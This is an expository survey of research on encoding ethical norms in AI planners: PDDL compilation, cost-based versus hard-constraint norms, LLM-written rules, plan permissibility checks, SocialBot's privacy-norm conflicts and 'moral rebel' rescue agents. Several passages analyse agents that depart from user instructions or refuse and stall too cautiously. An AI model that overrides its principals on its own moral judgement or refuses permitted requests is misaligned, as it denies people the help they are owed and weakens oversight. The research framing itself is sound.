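Many planners do not accept the constraints section, so a compiler first has to translate it into ordinary PDDL. A designer can also write that PDDL by hand, as Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) do in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. One of their rules for a robot arm that rearranges blocks is "Do not stack block1 on top of block2". They add a fact to the initial state that marks this pair as forbidden. They also add a precondition to the stacking action, which fails for any marked pair. The planner then rules out the forbidden move just as it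 would a physically impossible one.

### Four steps from a principle to a plan

Someone still has to think of the rules and write them in code. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, present a prototype that leaves the first draft of both to a large language model and has a person check it. The user goes through four pages:

1. **Input.** The user uploads the planning problem in PDDL, describes the initial state and any assumptions in words, and names the principles that matter, such as privacy or beneficence. The language model then proposes ethical rules in English.
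2. **Rules.** Each rule has one or more "ethical features", which are morally good or bad characteristics such as dishonesty. The model explains why it proposed each rule. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules, and gives every feature a significance level from 1 to 5.
3. **Code.** The language model turns the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL from Martin Jedwabny's doctoral thesis of 2022. The user compares the code with the English rules. A program then translates it into ordinary PDDL with action costs, and the planner Fast Downward searches for a plan.
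4. **Output.** The user sees the resulting plan next to the one that the same planner finds without the rules.

For the household robot, the user might enter "privacy", and the model might propose that entering a bedroom where someone is asleep invades that person's privacy. The user might set this feature to level 4 and delete a less sensible rule, such as one against looking at the address on the parcel.

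The translation determines how strictly the rules bind. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny et al., 2021) treats ethical rules as preferences and compiles them into soft goals, which a plan may leave unmet. Emil Keyder and Héctor Geffner showed in 2009 how a planner that supports only action costs can handle soft goals. In the household example, entering the bedroom would make the fact "privacy invaded" true. The translator adds two artificial actions to the end of the plan, and every complete plan must include one of them. One has zero cost but requires that "privacy invaded" is false. The other is available if the fact is true, and has a cost of, say, 20. The planner can then take the rule into account through action costs alone.

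### Why even a level 5 rule can give way

None of this removes a plan from consideration. The robot stays out of the bedroom only while the penalty for entering outweighs the detour.

Zhong and colleagues argue for flexible rules with the example of a car that may be justified in taking an unauthorised shortcut to get a passenger to hospital in an emergency, but may do better to follow the traffic rules on a leisure trip. With costs, the planner can weigh the shortcut against the harm of arriving late. But a designer could get the same behaviour from a prohibition with an exception for emergencies, and that prohibition would still apply in a traffic jam on a leisure trip.

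The goal is still a hard condition, so the errand outranks every ethical rule. If the hall is blocked and the bedroom is the only way to the porch, Fast Downward returns a plan through the bedroom whatever the significance level, because a valid plan must bring the parcel inside. This is tolerable when the rule is against waking Anna, but it would be alarming if the rule were against injuring her. To avoid this, the designer would have to make the errand a soft goal too, or keep the most serious rules as hard constraints.

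The method also depends on how the planner searches. Fast Downward can look for the lowest-cost plan, or save time by accepting one that may cost more. In the faster mode, it may return a plan that breaks a rule with a high penalty even though a compliant plan with a lower total cost exists. A hard constraint would rule out the violating plan in either mode. Zhong and colleagues don't specify which mode they use.

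Principles2Plan also does not give the costs for the five levels. If they were simply 1 to 5, two breaches at level 3 would outweigh one at level 5, just as minor violations can add up under Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights. With ten rules that a plan can break at most once each, costs of 1, 11, 121, 1,331 and 14,641 would prevent this. All five would also have to be multiplied by a number larger than the ordinary cost of any sensible detour.

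Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, avoid such arithmetic by using priority levels, as Hatschka does. They write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic. In one version of their method, the better of two plans satisfies more values at the highest priority level where the plans differ. The designer decides where the robot's own goals rank among the values by setting a number called the "degree of morality". At the lowest setting, the goals come before all the values, as the errand does in Principles2Plan. At the highest setting, they come last, so the robot would leave the parcel on the porch if fetching it broke any rule. Grandi and colleagues suggest limiting the range of settings so that a robot's goals can't override its safety values.

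### One norm as a duty and as a cost

In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) tested how much it matters whether a norm is treated as a prohibition or a cost. Their simulated robot patrols a warehouse laid out as a grid and has to visit a set share of the squares along the walls within a limited number of moves. The norm is to avoid entering a square where a person is standing.

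The planner is A*, a standard algorithm that builds routes square by square, always extending the one with the lowest estimated total cost. Jones and Wray changed one line of it for each version of the norm. To make the norm a duty, they changed the test for legal moves so that the search skips a square with a person in it, as it would a wall. To make it a matter of utility, they added a fixed amount to the cost of entering such a square.

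On one map, the robot could easily go around people. On the other, a patrol that avoided them took 30 moves, so with a limit of 29 the robot had to disturb someone or fail. Some versions also had a second stage of reasoning, which Jones and Wray call metacognition, that reviewed the result of the first search. The last column gives the number of reasoning cycles in Soar, the cognitive architecture that ran the robot.

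| Map | Version of the norm | Avoided people? | Completed the patrol? | Cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Duty | yes | yes | 5,055 |
| Easy | Cost of 2 | no | yes | 587 |
| Easy | Cost of 9 | yes | yes | 5,915 |
| Easy | Cost of 2, with review | yes | yes | 6,928 |
| Hard | Duty | yes, by never moving | no | 3,639 |
| Hard | Cost of 5 | no | yes | 1,448 |
| Hard | Cost of 9 | no | yes | 14,654 |
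| Hard | Duty, with review | no | yes | 3,913 |

On the easy map, any cost above 4 kept the robot away from people. On the hard map, the cost had to be above 8, and even then the robot went around them only if it had enough moves. A cost of 5, tuned on the easy map, would have let the robot walk into people on the hard one. The duty needed no tuning, but it made the robot stand still when no compliant route was short enough.

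The review stage repairs each version differently. When the duty leaves no acceptable plan, the robot searches again with permission to disturb one person, and then one more if necessary, so it breaks the norm no more often than the patrol requires. When the cost is 4 or less and the plan disturbs someone, the robot searches again with a cost of 5 if it has moves to spare. The repair to the duty seems better to me because it only counts people, whereas the number 4 comes from one map. However, that repair assumes that the patrol matters more than courtesy, which someone has to decide.

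Jones and Wray also point out that moral harms are much harder for a robot to estimate than physical effects. The robot can find out by trying that crossing a square with a barrel in it takes twice as long as crossing an empty one, but it can't so easily find out how bad it is to disturb a person. They suggest that a robot might therefore treat a norm as a duty by default when it doesn't know how bad breaking it would be. They have not yet compared the robot's routes with routes that people would choose.

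### Can a language model write the rule correctly?

A well-chosen cost doesn't help if it is attached to the wrong condition. Principles2Plan uses a language model to write both the English rule and the code, following a method from Zhong and colleagues' *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026). They report no user study, so nobody knows whether the prototype saves experts work or leads to plans that people find more acceptable. Their figures come from earlier tests of the method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an openly available model. The generated rules scored 0.82 on Sentence-BERT similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, and the model generated code successfully 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional.

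The similarity score is weak evidence for rules. "Tell the family about the fall" and "do not tell the family about the fall" share nearly all their words, so measures of this kind can rate them as close. The code also failed in more than one attempt in six, which makes the user's review important. But Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their intended users, who include experts in care or rescue work, probably don't know PDDL. A nurse could spot a bad rule in English but might not notice that the code differs from the English version.

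Huang and colleagues provide much more evidence on the coding step, although their constraints are not ethical. Their study, first published in October 2025 and later extended to newer models, used BlocksWorld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and CoinCollector, in which an agent walks through a house to find a coin. For each kind of task, they wrote 100 constraints of about a sentence, such as "You must visit the corridor before the pantry", and paired each constraint with one problem.

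The language models either wrote the plan themselves or described the problem in a formal language for a solver. The formal languages were PDDL, PDDL3, linear temporal logic and SMT, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. In some runs, the model first described the problem without the constraint and then edited its code to add it. A validator checked every resulting plan against PDDL that the researchers had written by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct results without the constraint and then with it, for two of the stronger models:

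| What the model wrote | Gemini-3-Flash, blocks | Gemini-3-Flash, coin | DeepSeek-R1, blocks | DeepSeek-R1, coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan itself | 98 → 59 | 93 → 57 | 91 → 54 | 89 → 49 |
| PDDL in one go | 97 → 60 | 90 → 52 | 69 → 40 | 65 → 26 |
| PDDL, then an edit | 97 → 74 | 88 → 57 | 75 → 42 | 62 → 39 |
| PDDL3 in one go | 95 → 58 | 93 → 48 | 61 → 29 | 54 → 21 |
| SMT in one go | 42 → 24 | 75 → 40 | 2 → 0 | 45 → 23 |
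| Temporal logic (coin tasks only) | – | 97 → 36 | – | 100 → 44 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved the success rate. PDDL3 did no better than PDDL, although it has operators made for such constraints. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more syntax errors, probably because the models' training data contained little PDDL3. The drop was steeper when meaningless labels replaced words like "block" and "stack". With these labels, Gemini still wrote correct PDDL for every problem without a constraint, but for only 31% of those with one, or 55% if it edited its code afterwards.

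The editing runs most resemble Principles2Plan, where the user supplies the PDDL and the model only has to add the rules. The best result in the table for a constrained task, Gemini's on the blocks, was only 74%. The constraints were also stated explicitly, so the models did not have to discover an unstated norm or interpret a principle as vague as privacy. The study had no human reviewer, though, and newer models may do better.

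Faulty code can also produce a correct plan by luck. Huang and colleagues checked 20 samples for this, found no cases, and conclude that the rate is negligible. That is too confident, because even if the true rate were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain no cases about 12% of the time. Such errors matter more for norms than for puzzles, because the household would reuse the faulty rule.

Even experts can encode the same sentence in ways that differ in meaning. In the hand-written PDDL, "You must visit the corridor before the pantry" becomes a precondition that only prohibits entering the pantry before the corridor. The instructions for writing temporal logic express such sentences as "not in the pantry until in the corridor", where "until" adds an obligation to reach the corridor eventually. If the coin were in the kitchen, where the agent starts, the PDDL version would let the agent take the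 coin and stop, while the temporal version would require it to visit the corridor before stopping.

### Checking a finished plan against a principle

A designer can also run the planner without norms and evaluate the plan afterwards. The ethical governor evaluated one attack at a time, but some plans are objectionable only as a whole. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, extended ethical principles from single actions to whole plans, and Krarup and colleagues build on that work.

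In the system of Krarup and colleagues, the designer gives every action and every fact a moral value, which may be positive, negative or zero. The program then tests the plan against one of three principles:

- **Deontology:** the plan contains no action with a negative value.
- **Utilitarianism:** no reachable final state has a higher total value than the plan's own.
- **Do no harm:** no bad fact that holds at the end is an effect of the plan.

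The main example is the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for five people, and a man can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. The death of the five has a value of −5 and their survival +5, while the death of the one person has a value of −1 and that person's survival +1. Pulling the lever and doing nothing both have a value of 0 as actions.

| Plan | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Do no harm |
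| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull the lever | permitted | permitted (5 − 1 = 4) | forbidden, because it causes a death |
| Do nothing | permitted | forbidden (−5 + 1 = −4) | permitted, because the five deaths are not its effect |

The deontological verdict depends entirely on how the designer labels the actions. An earlier paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), discusses a care robot trying to get an elderly man named Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will decommission it if he doesn't stay healthy. Because the designer has labelled lying as bad and begging as neutral, the principle forbids any plan that includes the lie. A test that counted only Frank's health at the end would pass both plans.

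Krarup and colleagues also build the principles into the planning problem, because a failed check doesn't produce a better plan. Deontology is the easiest to build in, since the program deletes every bad action. For "do no harm", it adds a marker for each bad fact to record whether an action in the plan produced it, then requires that no bad fact produced this way remains at the end. This "at end" condition is weaker than an "always" condition. A robot that walks through the bedroom and out again passes, even if the designer has labelled its presence there as bad.

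For utilitarianism, the program goes through the possible final states from best to worst and uses the planner to check whether each one is reachable. With 20 true-or-false facts, there are more than a million possible final states. If the best reachable state doesn't include the original goal, the program classifies the task as impermissible.

Users can then question a plan. If the planner follows "do no harm" and recommends doing nothing, the user can ask why the man shouldn't pull the lever. The program adds the lever to the problem as a requirement and searches for a permissible plan. It finds none, so it drops the principle, finds the plan that pulls the lever, and explains that this plan is impermissible because it causes a death. In the paper's example, the user is still not satisfied, switches to utilitarianism, and pulls the lever. This is a good way to learn how the principles differ,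 but it is a weak safeguard because a user who dislikes a verdict can keep changing the principle until the program permits the plan they want.

Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations online with 300 people and analysed the answers of 245. Participants read the robot's verdict on the lever, with a reason based on one of the principles, and then predicted its verdict on a related case, in which someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge. Those given the utilitarian reason were significantly more likely than those given either of the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing. Explanations that also covered the alternative action had no significant advantage over those that didn't. Participants were told to set aside their own moral judgement, so the results concern how well they understood the robot's principle, not whether they found its verdicts acceptable.

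## SocialBot: changing privacy norms as preconditions of a plan

With Principles2Plan, a person approves the rules before the planner runs, but in ordinary life people revise their rules as they go, often in a single sentence. Suppose Karli tells her care robot not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. When she has children, she says it must tell them about her health conditions. She makes these changes without rewriting the original rule, as people normally do.

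In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) use a story like this to introduce a planner that works out the current rule from a series of such statements. They tested it in SocialBot, a program that chats with people on Microsoft Teams and can tell them which foods, drinks and academic subjects other users like. SocialBot is not a physical robot, and its norms concern only what it may tell to whom.

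SocialBot's planning approach also works for robots, because its HTN planner works the same way whether the final action sends a message or turns a wheel. Each "method" for breaking up a task has its own preconditions. A hospital robot might have one method for delivering medicine that goes through a patient's room and another that uses the corridor. If the patient has forbidden visits, a norm in the first method's preconditions rules it out, leaving only the corridor method.

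As with the curtains, though, a robot on a five-minute delivery would have to check the rule again on the way, in case the patient had changed it.

### From a sentence to a precondition

SocialBot stores each statement about what is allowed as a "norm frame" with three slots. Karli's permission about her husband looks like this:

| Slot | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Context | X is Karli's husband |
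| Behaviour | the agent reveals Karli's prescriptions to X |
| Evaluation | optional |

These slots correspond to C, A and D in the notation N = D_C A. The evaluation can be obligatory, optional or impermissible. The program keeps each user's frames separate, so Karli's statements govern only information about Karli.

The frame records what Karli said, and the program has to infer from it what she believes. "Do not share my medical records" doesn't mention her mother, but the program infers that Karli would object if it told her mother about a prescription. Olson and colleagues call this inference an estimate, since Karli may not have thought of the exception yet.

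Suppose that Karli has told SocialBot that she likes artificial intelligence, and a colleague called Jan asks what Karli likes. The method for answering has four preconditions:

1. SocialBot can collect the facts of the current conversation.
2. Jan is asking about Karli's likes.
3. SocialBot has a stored preference that answers the question.
4. Karli believes that revealing this preference to Jan is permissible.

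If all four hold, SocialBot answers. If it finds no preference, it replies "I don't know". If it can't prove that the disclosure is permissible, it replies "Sorry, I can't say".

The fourth precondition is a hard constraint, but only on the methods that include it. If a programmer added a method for printing a list of everyone's favourite foods and left out the check, SocialBot would print Karli's. By contrast, a condition such as "always not φ" applies to every plan, whatever methods it uses.

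The program compares descriptions to decide whether a norm covers an act. Olson's thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), gives the example of deciding whether telling someone that Karli has dementia counts as sharing her medical records. The program creates a temporary set of facts in which the disclosure happens, adds its background knowledge, and checks whether "Karli's medical records are shared" follows. It does, because the background knowledge lists revealing dementia as one kind of sharing medical records. Without that entry, the program would not apply the norm.

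The thesis also has a frame for a physical action, which shows how easily an encoding can go wrong. Karli forbids cooking peppers with a plastic spatula, then adds that she doesn't mind it when her newborn son is asleep. Olson puts "her son is asleep" into the context slot of the existing frame and leaves the evaluation at "impermissible". Since a norm is active only when its context holds, the frame now forbids the cooking while the boy is asleep and does not apply when he is awake, the reverse of what Karli wanted. A separate permission with "her son is asleep" as its context would express her wish.

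### When nobody has said anything

The planner needs an answer even about acts that no statement covers. Olson and colleagues offer two defaults:

- **Prohibitive closure:** if the program can't prove that an act is permissible, it treats the act as impermissible.
- **Permissive closure:** if the program can't prove that an act is impermissible, it treats the act as permissible, which is weak permission.

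They recommend the prohibitive default for sensitive acts, such as sharing certain personal information, and the permissive default for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. SocialBot uses the prohibitive default. A care robot would need both, since under the prohibitive default alone it couldn't roll down the hall until someone gave it permission. Someone would therefore have to sort its actions into sensitive and harmless beforehand.

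That sorting matters because people leave many norms unstated. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act through a real or simulated body, gives a planner a first-person view of a scene and an ordinary goal, and scores it on a norm missing from the instructions. Two of its eleven task types are avoiding private rooms and respecting other people's belongings. A robot that knew only stated norms and used the permissive default for movement would enter the private room.

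In an earlier test of the language software on 105 sentences, Olson found that it recognised 48 of the 50 that stated a norm. The two it missed were permissions, one of them "You can play songs at concerts". Under the prohibitive default, a missed permission only makes the agent too cautious. But if Karli has said "You may share my medical records" and the software misses a later "Do not tell my husband", the agent will tell him.

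### Which statement wins

Karli's statements often conflict, and she rarely says which one should give way. Under the prohibitive default, the program uses this rule for a behaviour b in a context c:

permissible(b, c)  if  some permission P is active in c and covers b, and no prohibition defeats P

A prohibition that is active in c defeats P in either of two cases:

- Karli stated it after P, and it covers everything that P permits.
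- It covers b, and P also permits something that it does not cover. The order doesn't matter here.

A permission therefore survives a prohibition on the same act only if Karli stated it later and it is no broader than the prohibition. Her examples work out as follows:

| Karli's statements | How they relate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do not share my medical records", then "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | later, narrower permission | The agent may tell her husband about the prescriptions; everything else stays forbidden |
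| "You must share my health conditions with my children", then "Do not share my medical records" | later, broader prohibition | The agent may no longer tell even the children |
| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", in either order | narrower prohibition | The agent may share the records, but may not tell her husband about the prescriptions |
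| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | partial overlap | The agent may share the records unless doing so upsets her husband |

Olson and colleagues prove that the rule gives these results in general. They also argue that it never makes the same act both permissible and impermissible, so the planner always gets a definite answer.

If Karli wants her husband to hear bad news even though it will upset him, she has to say so explicitly. The prohibition on upsetting him already covers every case covered by "You may upset my husband by telling him my diagnosis", so this permission creates an exception if she states it after the prohibition. The agent also has to predict his reaction. If its background knowledge doesn't imply that the diagnosis will upset him, the prohibition doesn't apply and the agent tells him. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that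 the proofs assume the agent has the knowledge it needs.

The rule about broader prohibitions can cancel exceptions that the user meant to keep. Suppose Karli has made exceptions for her husband and children, and a year later tells the robot again, "Do not share my medical records." She may only be repeating her general rule, but the program cancels both exceptions. Wrongly withholding private information is usually safer than wrongly sharing it, but not if her husband collects her medicines and needs to know what they are.

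"Broader" and "narrower" refer only to the behaviour slot, so the slot in which a condition is placed can decide a conflict. Suppose Karli says, "When my parents are visiting, do not share my medical records," and a week later, "You may share my medical records." If the visit is in the context slot, both frames describe the same behaviour, so the later one takes precedence and the robot may discuss the records in front of her parents. If the first frame instead describes the behaviour as "sharing records in front of the parents", the prohibition is narrower and stays in force. Karli could not tell which encoding the program had used.

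The treatment of permissions deliberately departs from Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus's *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024). That calculus follows standard deontic logic, in which "you may share my records" means only that some way of sharing them is acceptable. The 2026 rule infers from the same permission that the agent may share any record with anyone, unless a prohibition applies. A planner needs an inference like this because it always has to judge a specific act.

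The 2024 paper also calls the maxim "the narrower norm wins" a red herring. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" don't conflict, because one can cook something else, so the narrower norm only seems to prevail. The paper holds that only the order of the statements settles real conflicts. That argument doesn't apply to the 2026 rules. Once "You may share my medical records" permits telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions, the narrower prohibition contradicts it, and the program resolves this by scope.

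Olson admits that such broad permissions will lead to unwanted conclusions when a speaker hasn't yet stated every exception. He considers the assumption reasonably safe because the speaker can add exceptions later. That is doubtful for privacy, since Karli may not realize an exception was needed until her husband already knows.

Under the permissive default, the rule printed in the thesis lets a later, narrower permission defeat a prohibition even when the permission doesn't cover the act in question. Taken literally, the rule would let Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions cancel her whole prohibition, and the robot could describe her diagnosis to a neighbour. Adding the condition that the act must fall under the permission would fix this.

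### The test on 1,536 dialogues

Olson and colleagues wrote 1,536 short synthetic dialogues to cover the possible combinations of conflicts, preferences and questions in SocialBot's domain. In each one, a user states two preferences and two norms, and then someone asks about that user's preferences. The researchers labelled every dialogue with the correct reply, and SocialBot gave that reply every time.

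This is good evidence that the language software, the conflict rules and the planner work together as their designers intended. It also goes further than a few hand-picked demonstrations, like the two scenarios for the ethical governor, because it covers the different types of conflict systematically. The accompanying statistical test adds little, because it rules out only that SocialBot was choosing at random among five possible replies, and no one would expect a program built from explicit rules to do that. A comparison with a simpler program would have been more informative. Of 20 dialogues that Olson prints, only four call for SocialBot to reveal a preference. These 20 are not a random sample, but a program that ignored every permission and refused whenever it had something to reveal would have scored 80% on them.

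The test covers only one kind of action, sharing a preference, and only the prohibitive default, so it could not have revealed the gap in the permissive rule. No dialogue has more than two norms, while Karli's story has three.

Because the researchers supplied the labels, a score of 100% also means only that SocialBot agrees with the researchers. In one dialogue, Plato says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the reply labeled correct is "I can't say". The prohibition covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates, while the permission covers only juice but applies to everyone. Because the two norms overlap only partly, the prohibition takes precedence. Many listeners would probably take the second sentence as an exception to the first, and no users judged which reading was right.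 Olson and colleagues are collecting conversations with real users but have not yet reported results from them.

The printed dialogues also show that SocialBot's refusals reveal information. Plato likes juice and has forbidden SocialBot to share his preferences about drinks. When Aristotle asks whether Plato likes juice, SocialBot replies, "I can't say." When he asks whether Plato likes pizza, which Plato has never mentioned, it replies, "I don't know." SocialBot looks up the preference before it checks the permission, so it refuses only when the true answer is yes. Aristotle could ask about every item on a menu and learn which ones Plato has told SocialBot he likes.

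Both replies are labeled correct, and SocialBot does comply with the norm as encoded, which forbids the action of revealing a preference. Plato would probably not accept the result, though, because the refusal can still give his preference away. Prohibiting the state "Aristotle knows that Plato likes juice" would have ruled out the refusal too, but the program would then have to work out what Aristotle can infer from each reply. For questions like these, it would be simpler to check for permission first and reply "I can't say" whenever SocialBot lacks it, whether or not there is anything to hide.

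### "You must tell my children"

SocialBot's planner treats every obligation as a permission, so "You must share my health conditions with my children" has the same effect as "You may share my health conditions with my children". The robot can answer if the children ask, but if they never ask, it can stay silent indefinitely without breaking a norm. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that norms in their system only constrain plans that the agent already has some other reason to carry out. The ethical governor used obligations in much the same way, to permit an attack that the controller had already proposed.

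This guarantees that the agent always has a compliant option, because doing nothing never breaks a norm. However, it can harm the patient in the painkiller example. Suppose one authority has stated both of the robot's duties. The duty to relieve pain becomes only a permission to give the drug. Both norms then concern the same behaviour, so the later one takes precedence. If the authority stated the prohibition last, the robot leaves the patient in pain and counts as fully compliant. The order of statements is a sensible guide to one person's changing wishes, but not to which of two duties matters more.

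The planner could instead turn each obligation into a goal, as Troquard and colleagues propose for the curtains. It would need a time for each goal, and Karli hasn't said whether to tell her children today or when they are old enough to understand. It would also have to detect when a duty has ended. If Karli later says that telling the children is optional, a planner with goals would have to drop that goal, whereas nothing changes for SocialBot's planner, because it has already reduced both statements to permissions. The 2024 calculus distinguishes obligatory from optional acts and can already derive that the duty has ended, but Olson leaves the step from an obligation to an intention for future work.

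## Search-and-rescue agents: what a prohibition costs the task

The SocialBot test recorded whether each reply was correct, but not what anyone lost when the program refused to answer. To measure how much a norm reduces task performance, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the norm. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo did this in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) with a simulated rescue vehicle and a prohibition on entering hazard zones. A "rebel agent" departs from its user's instructions, in this case for a moral reason.

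### The rescue grid

The map is a 20 × 20 grid containing the vehicle, five victims, a safe haven in the lower right corner, and five randomly placed hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells, which represent dangers such as fire, smoke or flooding. The user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue, called John in the researchers' illustration. To complete this rescue, the vehicle must pick John up within 45 time units and then take him to the safe haven. The other four victims have the same deadline, and the vehicle can carry two people at once.

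A normal move takes one time unit. A move into a hazard cell counts as a norm violation in both conditions. It takes five extra units in the "penalty" condition and no extra time in the "no-penalty" condition.

Five agents use the same HTN planner and differ only in the rules by which they change their task list on the way:

| Agent | Avoids hazard zones? | Picks up other victims? |
| --- | --- | --- |
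| Amoral | no | no |
| Utilitarian | no | yes, if this raises a utility score |
| Deontic | yes | no |
| Utilitarian-Deontic (UD) | yes | yes, if this raises the score |
| Dutiful | yes | yes, if this raises the score and John can still be rescued |

In each condition, all five agents faced the same 1,000 random maps.

### Replacing one action at a time

Suppose the next item on the Deontic agent's task list is action a, which would lead from the present state s to the state a(s). The agent compares a(s) with the results of the other actions it could perform in s:

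if some action b gives b(s) ≻ a(s), do b instead of a; otherwise do a

The symbol ≻ means "is normatively better than". A state in which the vehicle has stayed out of the hazard zones is better than an otherwise equivalent state in which it has entered one. The agent replaces only this action in the list.

The word "otherwise" makes this rule a strict preference rather than a hard constraint. If hazard cells surround the vehicle, the planned move *a* and every alternative lead into a hazard, so the vehicle carries out *a*. A hard constraint would exclude all these moves and leave the vehicle where it is. The rule is still much stricter than a penalty, because the vehicle never enters a hazard zone to save time when a hazard-free move exists.

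The rule's effect depends heavily on which actions count as alternatives. The agent can move, load a victim and unload a victim. If a programmer added "wait", the surrounded vehicle would always have a hazard-free alternative, and the rule would keep it there until every deadline had passed.

Deontic logicians usually interpret the norm "if A, then B is obligatory" as a strict preference for A with B over A without B, according to *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026).

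The experiment provides little evidence about cases where every option is hazardous. If the zones don't move, a vehicle that has just moved from one safe cell to another can always go back, so it can be trapped only if it starts out surrounded. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes an earlier agent that did have a hard constraint. The agent discarded every move into a "red zone", chose the remaining move that ended closest to its target, and was designed to stop if no permitted route was left. But the researchers left gaps between the red zones, so it never had to stop.

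Other planners are designed for cases where no strategy satisfies every rule. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes one that looks for a strategy satisfying the most important rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the idea to automated driving. A first planner searches for a trajectory that obeys every rule, and only if it fails does a second planner search for the trajectory with the least serious violations. A safety operator or a verification program should then approve the manoeuvre.

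Minimum-violation planners compare whole routes, while the Deontic agent compares single moves. Suppose the surrounded vehicle can leave to the west through one hazard cell or to the north through four. A minimum-violation planner would go west. The Deontic agent has no reason to prefer west, because both first moves enter a hazard.

### Why the norm helps in one condition and hurts in the other

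The three agents that avoid hazards committed no violations in either condition. The table shows the share of maps on which each agent completed the assigned rescue:

| Agent | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| UD | low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

Comparing the Amoral and Deontic agents isolates the norm's effect best, since neither picks up extra victims. The norm raised completion by about 9 percentage points when hazards caused delays and lowered it by about 19 points when they didn't. With 1,000 maps, chance alone would rarely move any of these figures by more than 3 points.

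The Deontic agent's own result hardly changed, because an agent that never enters a hazard never pays the time penalty. The reversal comes from the Amoral agent. Suppose John is 30 steps away and a hazard zone lies across the direct route:

| Route | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through four hazard cells | 30 + 4 × 5 = 50, too late | 30 |
| Around the zone | at most 34 | at most 34 |

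The Amoral agent takes the direct route in both conditions. With the penalty, it often arrives after the deadline, while the Deontic agent, by following the norm, happens to take the faster route. Without the penalty, the Amoral agent can't be late, because the longest direct route on this grid is 38 steps, well within the 45-unit deadline. Its perfect score in that condition therefore follows from the design of the test.

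The gain of 9 points is therefore weak evidence that norms help a robot do its job. It shows that the Amoral agent plans its routes badly when hazards slow it down. A planner that minimised travel time, without any norm, would also go around the zone. If John were inside a zone, it could reach him with one or two moves into hazard cells, which would add 5 or 10 units. *R-HTN* reports a similar advantage for norm-following agents, but there the ordinary agents started with 38 points and lost 20 for each move into or out of a red zone, so crossing a single zone took more points than they started with.

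The loss of 19 points is better evidence of how much the prohibition hinders the task. Detours explain little of it, because even a 38-step trip with four extra steps takes only 42 units. Most likely, John was inside a hazard zone on those maps and the Deontic agent would not go in. The five zones cover at most 80 of the 400 cells, so a victim at a random position would be inside one on up to 20% of maps, or slightly fewer if zones can overlap.

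The results for the agents that pick up extra victims suggest the same explanation. Without a time penalty, the norm lowers completion from 0.633 for the Utilitarian agent to 0.507 for the UD agent, a relative fall of 20%. The relative fall from the Amoral to the Deontic agent is 19%. If the norm puts John out of reach on about a fifth of the maps, it should remove about a fifth of either agent's successes, as it does here. A breakdown of the failures by John's position would settle whether this is the cause, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't give one.

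The loss in task performance from a prohibition can be quite different in another environment. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) measured it in Craftax, a survival game in which killing cows and other harmless creatures is an easy way to get food, though an agent can grow plants instead. Without a norm, the trained agent scored about 37 points and killed a creature in 95% of episodes. Agents trained to kill almost nothing scored about 31, or 84% as much, and the loss was roughly the same for all four training methods. When the rule allowed one killing per episode, the loss fell from about 6 points to about 3.

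In that study, the choice of method affected how violations were spread across episodes. Among three agents with similar scores, one killed more than once in 0.4% of episodes and another did so in 13.8%. An average can therefore hide a few very bad episodes. The rescue experiment also reports averages, but an average of zero violations means there were none on any map.

### Keeping the assigned rescue

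Agents that pick up extra victims can fail John without entering a hazard zone, simply by arriving too late. The UD agent considers a detour to another victim v if v is within five cells and the vehicle has room. It goes if v passes this test:

Allowed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

"Allowed" means that v is not in a hazard zone. The state s′ is the one the agent predicts for the moment when it has picked v up, and U is the utility score:

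U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The Dutiful agent adds a condition:

Allowed(s, v) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

"CanStillSucceed" means that the vehicle can still reach John before his deadline if it fetches v first.

For example, suppose 20 time units have passed and John is 22 steps away, so the vehicle would reach him at time 42. Another victim, Sheila, is 4 steps away in the opposite direction. Picking her up adds 50 to the score and takes 4 time units, so the UD agent goes to her. It is then 26 steps from John and would reach him at time 50, five units too late. The Dutiful agent makes the same calculation but continues toward John, because he would die if it made the detour.

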